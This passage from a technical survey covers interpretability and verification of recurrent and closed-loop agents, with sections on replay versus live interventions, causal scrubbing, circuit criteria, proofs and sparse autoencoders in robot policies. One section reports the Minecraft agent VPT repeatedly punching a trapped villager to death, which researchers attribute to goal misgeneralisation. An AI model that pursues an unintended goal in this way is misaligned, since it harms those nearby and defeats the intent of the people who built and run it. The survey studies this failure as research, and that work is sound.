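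After an edit, replay can also give the network observations that contradict the agent's actions. In the example, the agent's action should move it to −0.4, but the next observation still puts it at zero. The network may never have received such a contradiction in training, so its response could be misleading.

### When the two parts do not add up

The two parts add up to the total in this example because every equation is linear. They may not add up if the agent has gates. Suppose a gate multiplies a stored value by an observation, and both are 1. An edit doubles the stored value, and the resulting action doubles the observation. Either change alone would raise the product by 1, but together they raise it by 3.

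Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, dealt with a similar problem. They wanted to know how much of an action's effect on the final outcome travels through agents' later actions and how much through the state of the environment. Measuring each route separately against the original episode gives two numbers that need not add up to the total. They therefore measured the second route from the point where the first had left off:

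$$Y_{11} - Y_{00} = (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11} - Y_{10}).$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome. The first subscript is 1 if the later actions have changed, and the second is 1 if the state has. The same method gives an exact split for the gate, but it assigns 1 to the first route and 2 to the second, so the split depends on the order.

In one simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a clinician and an AI system treated a patient with sepsis, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI system at one step, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. The researchers attributed 45.6% of the override's effect to the later decisions and 54.4% to the patient's condition. Such estimates require an assumption about how chance events would have turned out in an episode that never happened.

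### Agent and environment as one system

Another approach is to describe the agent and its environment with a single set of equations. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) does this for agents without memory. If $\pi$ is the policy and $T$ is the rule by which the environment changes, then

$$s_{k+1} = T(s_k, \pi(s_k)),$$

so each state determines the next. For an agent with memory, the combined state also has to include the hidden state. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, stack the two into one vector. For the example above, this gives

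$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ h_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.4 \\ 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ h_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network's own recurrent weight is 0.5, so in replay a disturbance halves at each timestep. The combined matrix has two complex eigenvalues of magnitude 0.71, so in the closed loop the disturbance oscillates and fades more slowly. Reversing the sign of the policy head, so that $a_t = 0.4h_t$, doesn't change the hidden states in replay. But it raises the largest eigenvalue of the combined matrix to 1.58, so even a small disturbance moves the agent further and further from its starting point.

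Ger and Barak trained recurrent networks to push a moving mass to a target, given only the mass's position. One network learned by acting on the mass, while an identical one learned open-loop, by copying the outputs of an already trained network on random inputs. Partway through training, the copying network became much worse at controlling the mass, although it was getting better at copying. Its small output errors changed the inputs it received next, and its training had never penalised this effect.

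The network that learned by acting first pushed the mass back in proportion to its distance from the target, which made it overshoot by more each time. Control became stable only once the network had learned to infer the mass's velocity, when the largest eigenvalues of the combined system fell below 1 in magnitude. Ger and Barak found that they needed the eigenvalues of the combined system, not just the network's, to understand these stages.

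Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a nonlinear system in much more detail. The agent moves left and right beneath a falling object, and must catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven distance sensors and a network of 14 neurons, whose weights came from an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. Sixteen equations describe the whole system, one for each neuron and two for the object's position relative to the agent. The agent scored an average of 97% over 10,000 random trials.

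At a distance, the two shapes produce very similar sensor readings. The agent centres the object and then scans back and forth across it, which probably accentuates the small differences. To explain the scanning, Beer studied separately how the object's position affects the agent's movement and how that movement changes the object's relative position. To study the first effect, Beer fixed an object at each point in the agent's field of view and calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually settle. The resulting map shows where the agent would move towards the object and where it would move away.

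Beer then followed real trials across the map. The neurons take time to respond to new inputs, so the agent repeatedly overshoots the object. When the object is a circle, the agent ends up in a central region where it stops moving. A diamond is wider, which enlarges the regions that push the agent away, so the agent leaves before it can settle.

The agent's response also depends on the object's motion. When Beer held objects still very close to the agent, it centred diamonds and avoided circles, the opposite of what it does when they fall, even though its network had not changed. Its reaction to a stationary shape is therefore not enough to predict which shapes it will catch.

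Beer correctly predicted from his analysis that the agent would catch diamonds of certain widths greater than any it had encountered during evolution. He also correctly predicted that briefly cutting a particular connection between two neurons, just as a circle entered the central region, would make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle.

Beer concludes that the behaviour is a property of the agent and environment together, not of either alone. But Beer argues that explaining it requires breaking the system into parts, and the second prediction came from doing so. It is unclear how well the method would extend to larger agents, because Beer analysed only one very small agent and could not visualise all 16 dimensions even in that case.

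### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

Nobody can write comparable equations for an agent in a large three-dimensional game. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied one such agent, Video PreTraining (VPT), a 250-million-parameter model that plays Minecraft. VPT first learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing. It was then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, which involves chopping trees, crafting a series of tools and mining several materials.

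VPT is a transformer agent that receives 20 frames per second and keeps a record of the last 128, which cover 6.4 seconds. It makes a diamond pickaxe in only about 2% of episodes, taking 3 to 10 minutes when it succeeds, but it gets as far as an iron pickaxe in about 80%. It must therefore have some way to detect which stage of the task it has reached.

Jucys and colleagues examined VPT's attention weights. Across its 64 attention heads, VPT always attended to the last three or four frames. It also attended to a few older key frames, such as one showing a block it had just destroyed or a message announcing that it had made a stone pickaxe. The researchers suggest that the recent frames show what has just happened and that the key frames help VPT recognise its current stage, though they call the second interpretation speculative and say it needs more evidence.

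Another possibility is that VPT tracks its progress through the screen, where part of its inventory is always visible. If the inventory contains a stone pickaxe but no iron one, the next step is probably to find iron. Each tool VPT makes would then guide its later actions by changing what it sees, even after the frames of it making the tool have dropped out of memory.

Jucys and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because VPT copes well when items are in different slots, or in parts of the inventory that are visible only when it opens a menu. They think VPT probably uses past frames too. But a 6.4-second record of those frames can't include a menu that VPT last opened a minute ago. VPT may instead rely on other visible signs of progress, such as being underground, or open the menu again.

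Jucys and colleagues gave VPT enough logs at the start of an episode to make a crafting table. On the first attempt, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. They then ran over 500 more episodes before it did this again. In most of the other episodes, it crafted something from the logs and carried on with the task, as one would expect if it uses its inventory to choose what to do next. They describe their behavioural experiments as anecdotes, not proof of a mechanism.

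The visible world cannot completely replace VPT's memory. When the researchers reset the memory at every timestep, VPT struggled to reach a tree, chopped a single log and failed to craft anything. VPT may need its short memory to complete actions such as moving items around a menu, and use the inventory and surroundings to track its progress through the longer task, but nobody has tested this directly.

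The 500 episodes also show that closed-loop experiments are slow and hard to repeat exactly. VPT samples its actions at random, so runs that start identically can soon diverge. Each run takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so 500 runs take about 125 hours. For their ablations, Jucys and colleagues therefore replayed a recording of 300 frames. Without an ablation, VPT's action probabilities were the same on every replay. The researchers set each of VPT's 8,192 attention outputs to zero in turn and found that single outputs mattered only when VPT was uncertain whether to attack.

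A component that affects an agent's outputs on recorded episodes may matter little when the agent acts in the environment. In *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023) found an attention head in VPT that encodes attacking, which is also how the agent chops trees. Yet removing the head had little effect on VPT's performance. A likely reason is that if the agent fails to swing at a tree on one timestep, the tree is still there on the next, so it can try again.

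The environment's response also affected whether VPT kept attacking a villager. Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and used invisible barriers to keep it there. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. In ordinary villages, VPT also sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but they ran away and VPT stopped attacking.

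Jucys and colleagues conclude that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. They classify this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. The explanation fits the behaviour, including one episode in which VPT punched the villager and then chopped the logs above. But it is an interpretation of the agent's behaviour, not of a traced circuit.

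They also tried a simple fix: blocking any attack unless VPT gave it a probability of at least 99%. VPT then left the villager alone and made a wooden pickaxe, but it got stuck trying to dig through grass. A replay could have shown which attacks the rule would block, but not that the agent would get stuck.

### Using the environment as memory

The idea that an agent can store information outside itself is older than VPT. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes agents that can set and read memory bits in their environment. In one task, an agent has to shuttle between a loading point and an unloading point. The policy itself needs no memory, because the agent sets a bit when it reaches the unloading point and then reads that bit as a signal to keep going right until it reaches the loading point.

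*Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* reports that agents with no internal memory or external bits can also cope when identical sensor readings call for different responses. Such an agent always responds the same way to the same reading, so it can succeed only by moving to where the readings differ.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a formal account of this kind of memory. They call an observation an artifact if receiving it guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows that someone previously saw the page unfolded. They proved that if a history $H$ contains an artifact, there is a sequence $H'$ with one observation fewer that is equally informative about the next observation:

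$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H').$$

They then trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. The agents used only the current observation, which showed the nearby squares. When the shortest path was marked on the ground, linear agents with 16 weights per action earned more reward than those with 64 weights per action and no marked path. Without a marked path, linear agents needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal.

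In another experiment, the agent left a gradually fading trail as it moved, so it could see where it had been. Agents with a trail earned more reward at nearly every network size, and at one size they did at least as well as larger agents without one. Martin and colleagues did not design this benefit, since they did not reward the agents for leaving or following a trail.

These results show that marks in the environment can reduce the number of weights an agent needs, but not that marks can replace the contents of a recurrent memory, because none of the agents had one. Random paths and fixed landmarks helped too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from making places easier to tell apart. One could test a recurrent agent by erasing its trail partway through an episode and checking whether its hidden state made up for the loss.

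### How the network keeps track of its own actions

An agent may also need to remember what it has just done. A Sokoban player can see the result of its last move, but a robot in a featureless corridor may get the same observation whichever way it turns. Because the policy head usually samples actions at random, the previous hidden state doesn't determine which action the agent took. Some designs therefore feed the last action back into the recurrent core.

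Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of doing this. Let $v_t$ contain the new observation and the old hidden state, and let $\phi$ be a nonlinear function. The two main versions are

$$h_t = \phi(Wv_t + u_{a_{t-1}} + b) \quad \text{and} \quad h_t = \phi(W_{a_{t-1}} v_t).$$

The additive method adds a learned vector $u$ that depends on the last action. The multiplicative method uses a different weight matrix for each action, so the action changes how the network updates everything in memory.

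In one test, the agent moved around a ring of ten positions, only one of which had a distinctive observation, so it had to keep track of how far it had moved. Multiplicative networks made the most accurate predictions among networks with about the same number of weights. In an ordinary T-Maze, action inputs made little difference, because the meaning of the cue doesn't depend on what the agent does. But when the agent also had to turn to face different directions, networks without action inputs failed to learn the task, and additive networks didn't learn it within the 300,000 timesteps allowed. Multiplicative networks did best, but one for Atari games could need about 38 million weights instead of 2 million.

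Feeding the agent's last action back into its network adds a direct path from that action to the next hidden state in the unrolled graph. In replay, the researcher must then choose whether to feed the network the recorded action or the one it has just selected. The update rule may also differ between actions, so a map of fixed points made for one action may not apply to the others.

### Interventions when other agents respond

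Other agents can respond to an intervention and change its effects. *MAGIC* (2026), a training method for teams of agents, therefore measures the effect of a replaced action over several timesteps, while every agent can react. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, note that editing a robot policy's activations also changes its future observations.

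*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used both replay and closed-loop play. Pairs of language models played ten-round games, each choosing A or B every round. Each model read the game's history as text, so its past actions became part of its later input. In some games, the models could exchange short messages before choosing, which reduced how often they changed their action from one round to the next by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite.

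The researchers then replayed recorded histories with and without the partner's latest message. The message reduced expected switching by only 13 points in Qwen and had no clear effect in Granite. The replayed histories still contained the results of earlier messages, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from live play. Lorè and colleagues suggest that messages affect Granite largely through how the interaction builds up over several rounds.

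The closed-loop test used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated messages about mutual benefit from messages about self-interest. They removed this direction whenever a player chose an action, much as the CoinRun researchers removed object features, and let the resulting actions enter the history. When they did this at layer 22 of Qwen, switching rose from 6% to 70%.

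After the ablation, Qwen alternated between A and B rather than choosing at random. Its average uncertainty in each round was about the same as if it had given one action a probability of 97%. No test of a single round could have revealed this alternation.

However, Lorè and colleagues did not compare this ablation with removing a random direction. That comparison matters because random edits sent the Sokoban agent along the longer path in more than a quarter of levels. Without it, the experiment shows that Qwen's play is sensitive to the ablation, but not that the effect is specific to that direction.

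## How to test whether an account is complete

An account of an agent can be complete in some respects but not in others. The table illustrates four kinds of gap with the T-Maze agent whose memory units $m$ and $n$ both store the cue.

| Coverage of | A partial account of the T-Maze agent | How to find the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components | It describes $n$ but not $m$ | Randomise everything the account leaves out |
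| Inputs | It holds only for mazes with one cue | Show the agent a second cue |
| Timesteps | It explains the turn, but not how the cue lasts until then | Change the memory early and let the agent run |
| Detail | It says that the agent remembers the cue, but gives no update rule | Predict the memory after every update |

Researchers have not agreed on one standard for all four. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the standards of interpretability research as still evolving.

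### Swapping activations between runs

An account is often a simple algorithm plus a claim about which activations hold each of its variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of when such an algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

Researchers check this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that supposedly hold the variable. They then run it on another input, the base, but insert the recorded activations. Finally, they make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Over many pairs of inputs, the score is

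$$\Pr_{b,s}\left[N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = A_{v \leftarrow v(s)}(b)\right],$$

where $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $h$ the activations, $v$ the variable, $b$ the base and $s$ the source.

Suppose the algorithm for the T-Maze stores the cue in $v$ and turns towards it, and the agent's policy head uses only $n$. If we match $v$ to $n$, the score is 100%. If we match $v$ to $m$, the swap never changes the agent's turn, so the agent and the algorithm agree only when both mazes have the same cue, which is half the time. A probe for the cue would score 100% on either unit.

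In the unrolled graph, $n$ has a copy at every timestep. The same weights update every copy, so the account should apply to all of them, and we can also swap values between different timesteps. For example, we can copy the memory from halfway through a left-cue maze into the start of a right-cue maze, just before the cue appears. The memory then receives a left cue followed by a right one, and the agent's turn shows whether the agent adds cues, keeps the newest or keeps the first. Swaps between matching timesteps of ordinary mazes would not distinguish these rules.

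Researchers still have to choose which activations to match with which variables. If they test the wrong matches, they may miss existing structure. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges this limitation.

### Causal scrubbing

An account also implies that everything it leaves out is unimportant. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test this implication together with the account's explicit claims.

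The procedure starts at the network's output and works backwards. For each component that matters according to the account, it replaces the activation with one from another input, chosen at random from those where the matching variable has the same value. For components that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any random input. It then does the same for whatever feeds into each important component, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the account is right, performance should stay the same.

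Suppose the T-Maze agent's head reads $m + n$ but the account includes only $n$. Setting $m$ to zero changes no action, so this test doesn't reveal the omission. Causal scrubbing instead replaces $m$ with its value from a random maze. Half the time this value has the opposite sign to $n$, so the sum is zero and the agent has to guess. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, which shows that the account is missing a unit.

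Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial accounts recovered 88% and 84% of the network's performance, but the combined account recovered only 72%. A more specific account permits more replacements, which makes the test harder to pass. An account of how a small language model continues repeated text recovered 35% at first, and 86% after the researchers added more pathways and some special cases.

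It is unclear how good these scores are. One of the researchers later said they did not know what the percentages meant, or whether explanations this incomplete would be useful. A high score can also be misleading. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it may miss a component that suppresses a useful one, because leaving that component out can improve performance.

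The algorithm is even harder to apply to a recurrent agent, because it handles every path from input to output separately and recurrence multiplies the paths. In a DRC(3,3), even without the cell states and pooled summaries, 40 paths lead from the observation to the top layer's output in one timestep. Over two timesteps there are 1,277, and over three almost 40,000. Replacements are also hard to find, since few Sokoban levels share a complete plan.

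Every timestep uses the same weights, so researchers could instead scrub single updates from randomly chosen timesteps, matching the plan at one square at a time. This would test the account of the update rule, but not whether small errors build up over an episode. It also would not test the loop through the environment, because the replacement activations come from recorded episodes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

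*Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues, 2023) studies how a language model predicts which name comes next in a sentence, and proposes three criteria for circuits. Let $M$ be the full network, $C$ the circuit, and $F(X)$ the performance when every component outside $X$ is set to its average.

- **Faithfulness:** $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$.
- **Completeness:** $F(C \setminus K)$ is close to $F(M \setminus K)$ for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
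- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other circuit components such that $F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))$ differs substantially from $F(C \setminus K)$.

For the T-Maze agent whose head reads $m + n$, a circuit containing only $n$ is faithful, because $n$ is enough to choose the correct turn, but it is not complete. If we remove $n$ from both the circuit and the full agent, the agent still turns correctly using $m$, while the circuit does no better than chance. Adding $m$ makes the circuit complete. The larger circuit is also minimal, because each unit matters once the other is removed. If the head reads only $n$, $m$ never matters, so a minimal circuit must leave it out.

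Fully testing completeness is impractical for large circuits. The Sokoban agent's 59 path channels have about $6 \times 10^{17}$ subsets, so researchers could test only some of them.

Researchers would also have to decide whether a component means a layer or one timestep's copy of it. In an ordinary T-Maze, the encoder's output matters only at the first timestep. A circuit defined timestep by timestep could therefore drop every later copy of the encoder and still meet all three criteria, but it would wrongly suggest that the agent ignores a second cue. Searches that delete weights, like the one Sobotka used on DreamerV3, avoid this problem because deleting a weight affects every timestep.

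*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

### Explanations as short proofs

All of these tests use samples of inputs, so they can miss rare failures. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used explanations to prove that a network performs at least as well as some bound $b$:

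$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] \ge b.$$

One study scored each explanation by the length of the proof built from it and by how close the proven accuracy bound $b$ is to the true accuracy. A proof that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but it is very long and requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation shortens the proof by making most of those runs unnecessary.

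Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks paid more attention to larger numbers and copied what they attended to. The researchers used this mechanism to write shorter proofs, in which they assumed the worst case for any part they had not explained.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
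| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's three pathways separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism to avoid checking cases | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation is only approximate. Among proofs of similar length, those that relied on a more faithful approximation generally gave better bounds.

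Small unexplained errors were a major obstacle. When the researchers approximated several matrices separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the bound useless even though the actual error was small.

Recurrence could make this much worse. Suppose an account adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each update, and each update can magnify existing errors by 10%. After 100 timesteps, the total error could reach about $138{,}000\varepsilon$. If each update instead shrinks existing errors by 10%, the total never exceeds $10\varepsilon$. It should therefore be easier to prove things about memories that settle into attractors.

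Shared weights can also shorten a proof. For the original T-Maze agent, we only need to check that the first cue sets $n$ to +1 or −1, that an update without a cue leaves $n$ unchanged, and that the head outputs the correct turn for each value. By induction, the agent turns correctly after a corridor of any length. Without the update rule, we would have to test each length separately.

### Recurrent networks with fewer than 500 weights

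The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies mechanistic explanations of neural networks, has tried to explain some very small recurrent networks completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes three that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Memory units | Sequence length | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | over 99.99% | Full |
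| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly full, though less certain |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without sampling its answers. For the smallest network, the difference between the two output scores always has the form $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where the positive numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which region the inputs fall in. In four of the six regions, knowing whether $a_0$ or $a_1$ is larger is enough to show that the answer is always correct. In the other two regions, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within about one part in 2,048. This implies an error rate of around 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

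ARC judges whether this is a full understanding by counting the bits of surprising facts the explanation relies on. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing $a_0$ and $a_1$ in four regions adds 4, and their near-equality in the other two adds 22. The total is 40. An explanation is full if its total, including any surprise that remains afterwards, is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. ARC considers 40 a plausible match for that number.

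Part of the 432-weight network is also easy to follow. After rescaling, two of its memory units approximately obey

$$p' = \max(0,\ p + q), \qquad q' = \max(0,\ x - p - q).$$

Two units, $p$ and $q$, together track the largest number so far. If the inputs are 3, 5 and 4, the pair $(p, q)$ starts at (0, 0) and becomes (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0), and its sum always equals that maximum. Three more units each subtract the latest input from a maximum. One uses the maximum of all the inputs so far, and the other two each leave out one particular input. But most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

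In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, one reader fitted a formula that explained 99.2% of the variation in four units' activations, but called this far from a complete explanation. Another reader in the same discussion found that almost any ablation badly hurt the network's accuracy, so the unexplained units can't be ignored.

ARC's standard is stricter than many uses of interpretability need, and it measures something other than how well an account describes individual decisions. But these networks are simpler than an agent because their outputs never affect their inputs. The Sokoban agent also has about 3,000 times as many weights as the largest of these three networks.

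### Verifying recurrent policies

Formal verification tries to prove that a policy has a given property, such as never steering into an obstacle. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes methods that check single decisions from those that check whole trajectories. Single-decision methods are more mature, but a policy that passes these checks at every timestep can still become unsafe as small errors accumulate.

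Verifying a recurrent policy also requires knowing which hidden states can occur. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that computing the exact share of these states that lead to a bad action is #P-hard, and so impractical for all but small networks. To estimate the share instead, they record hidden states during training and train a classifier on them to recognise which hidden states the agent could have in a given situation. They then generate random hidden states, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to a bad action.

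The experiments used agents with GRU memories on grids with obstacles. The table compares the resulting estimates with those from a slower method, which uses the same classifier but calculates the share without sampling, and with those from random sampling without the classifier.

| Grid | GRU units | Slower method | Sampling with classifier | Sampling without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 seconds | 1.42% | 23.87% |
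| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds | 13.37% | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79% | 4.94% |

Sampling a million hidden states took less than 0.03 seconds. Without the classifier, most of the apparent failures came from hidden states the agent would never have. The 8 × 8 agents had performed well in training, so their average return had not revealed the problem. But the percentages are shares of hidden states, not of episodes, so a state that almost never occurs can count as much as a common one. The estimates also depend on how well training covered the possible histories.

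In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) calculate every state that a recurrent controller and its environment could reach after a given number of timesteps, starting from a set of initial states. Each unit that might be either on or off makes the calculation more complex, so they can treat some units approximately, which gives a larger set that still contains every reachable state. Their example has 10 recurrent units and covers five timesteps. They also model the environment as a recurrent network, so a guarantee applies to the real environment only if that network is accurate enough.

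Verification can cover every input in a chosen set, but a proof that an agent avoids obstacles does not necessarily explain how it avoids them. An account of the agent's memory could still help with verification by identifying which hidden states the agent can reach.

### When small errors add up

Suppose an account correctly predicts 99% of an agent's actions, and its errors are independent. The probability that it reproduces a 100-step episode exactly is

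$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

To reproduce 99% of such episodes, it would have to predict about 99.99% of actions.

An account's errors in predicting the agent's actions are rarely independent in practice. With the same rate of action agreement, an account could reproduce 99% of episodes exactly if all its errors fell in the other 1%, or none if every episode contained one error. Action agreement alone is therefore a poor measure of how well an account reproduces whole episodes. Researchers also often measure it on states from the agent's own episodes. If the account's predictions determined the actions instead, one early mistake could lead to situations that the test never covered.

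Another measure is recovered reward, the share of the agent's advantage over a baseline that remains when the account chooses the actions:

$$\frac{R_{\text{account}} - R_{\text{baseline}}}{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Scoring an account by how much of the agent's reward it recovers gives more weight to mistakes that matter, but a different strategy can earn the same reward. The Atari policies that Danesh and colleagues pruned kept their scores while ignoring the screen. An account can also do better than the agent. ARC used its partial understanding of the 432-weight network to build a larger one by hand, which reached 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the original. The hand-built network would recover more than 100% of the original's performance, but it could not predict most of the original's mistakes.

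Trajectory match, the share of episodes that the account reproduces exactly, is stricter but can penalise harmless differences. A Sokoban agent might push a box down and then right, while the account predicts right and then down. Random action choices also cause mismatches. If an agent chooses one action with probability 97% and another with probability 3% at every timestep, two identical copies will make the same choices for 100 timesteps only about 0.25% of the time. Researchers can avoid these random mismatches by giving the agent and the account the same random numbers.

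| Measure | How a wrong account can score well | How a good account can score badly |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | Its few errors are on the moves that decide the outcome | The agent often chooses between equally good moves |
| Recovered reward | It earns the same reward with a different strategy | One rare mistake makes a level unsolvable |
| Trajectory match | The test covers only familiar situations | It predicts the same moves in a different order |

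A stronger test would be to run the agent and the account from the same starting point, with the same random numbers, and record when they first differ and whether the difference affects the outcome. Researchers could then repeat the comparison after editing the agent's memory or changing the environment, and check whether the account also predicts the agent's failures.

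## Whether larger agents can be explained in full

The networks that researchers have explained most thoroughly are small. The Sokoban agent has 1.29 million weights, and researchers could inspect all 96 of its channels by eye. The robot policies described below have up to 7 billion weights, so researchers need automatic ways to find units worth studying and to trace how those units affect one another.

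### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

A single unit in a large network often seems to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as features, which researchers hope will be easier to interpret. It converts the activations $x$ into a list $z$ that is mostly zeros, then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

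$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and researchers usually name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates a layer's computation, using sparse features to predict the layer's output from its input. Researchers can then follow features from one layer to the next, as Lin and colleagues did in the chess network.

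An attribution graph combines such steps into an account of one output. Its nodes are the input tokens (the small pieces a transformer splits its input into), the features and the possible outputs. Its edges estimate how much each node contributes to later ones. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds and describes these graphs automatically, using the network's own neurons as features. It keeps a neuron if the neuron's activation times its gradient exceeds 0.5% of the total to be explained. It then groups neurons that depend on similar inputs and have similar effects, and a language model describes each group.

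The test questions included "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier manual studies had found that language models first retrieve Texas and then Austin, and the automated method recovered a similar circuit. To score the descriptions, a second model used them to predict what each group responds to and which outputs it promotes. For effects on outputs, predictions from the automated descriptions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.65 for predictions from descriptions written by people. For inputs, the two kinds of description did about equally well.

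These graphs leave out part of the computation. To make the network easier to trace, Arora and colleagues hold its nonlinear steps fixed at their effect on the current input. They also ignore how the queries and keys determine the attention weights. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to an entry with the value 2, so the entry contributes 1.8. The graph can trace where the 2 came from but not why the weight was 0.9, so it could not be used to predict a weight of 0.1 on another prompt. MemoryDT retrieves its instruction by attention, so a graph like this could trace the instruction's effect on the agent's turn without explaining why the head retrieved the instruction.

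Graphs built from sparse autoencoders or transcoders also leave out the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, which may contain information that the network uses. In an agent, even a small error can change the next action and therefore what the agent observes afterwards.

### Reconstruction errors in robot policies

Vision-language-action policies control robots from camera images and a written instruction. Many consist of a vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert, which generates the movements. The policies described here learned mainly from demonstrations rather than reward, but like reinforcement learning agents, they act in a closed loop.

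In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how reconstruction error affects such a policy. They trained sparse autoencoders on two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the policy carried out simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

| Policy and layer | Variation explained by the reconstruction | Normal success rate | Success rate with the reconstruction |
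|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

A reconstruction that explained 99.9% of the variation in OpenVLA's activations stopped the robot from completing any task, while a less accurate reconstruction did not harm π0.5. An offline measure of accuracy would have missed OpenVLA's failure. OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 discrete levels, so a small error can make it choose the wrong level. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost motionless. The camera image then stopped changing, so nothing prompted the policy to start moving again.

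### Features tied to events

Researchers can't name a feature by listing the words it promotes when the model outputs robot actions. Jin and colleagues instead looked for features whose activation changes at important moments in a task. They reduced the path of the robot's hand to a few waypoints, chosen so that straight lines between them stayed close to the real path. They then grouped waypoints that looked alike and occurred at similar stages of the task, which gave events such as approaching, grasping and releasing. They scored each feature by how closely its activation followed a spike or a step at these events.

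In the last layer of OpenVLA, setting the top features to zero one at a time, while leaving the unreconstructed part of the activations in place, lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points on average. Removing the most active features lowered it by less than 5 points, and removing random ones had almost no effect. The timing of a feature's activity was therefore a better guide to its importance than the strength of that activity.

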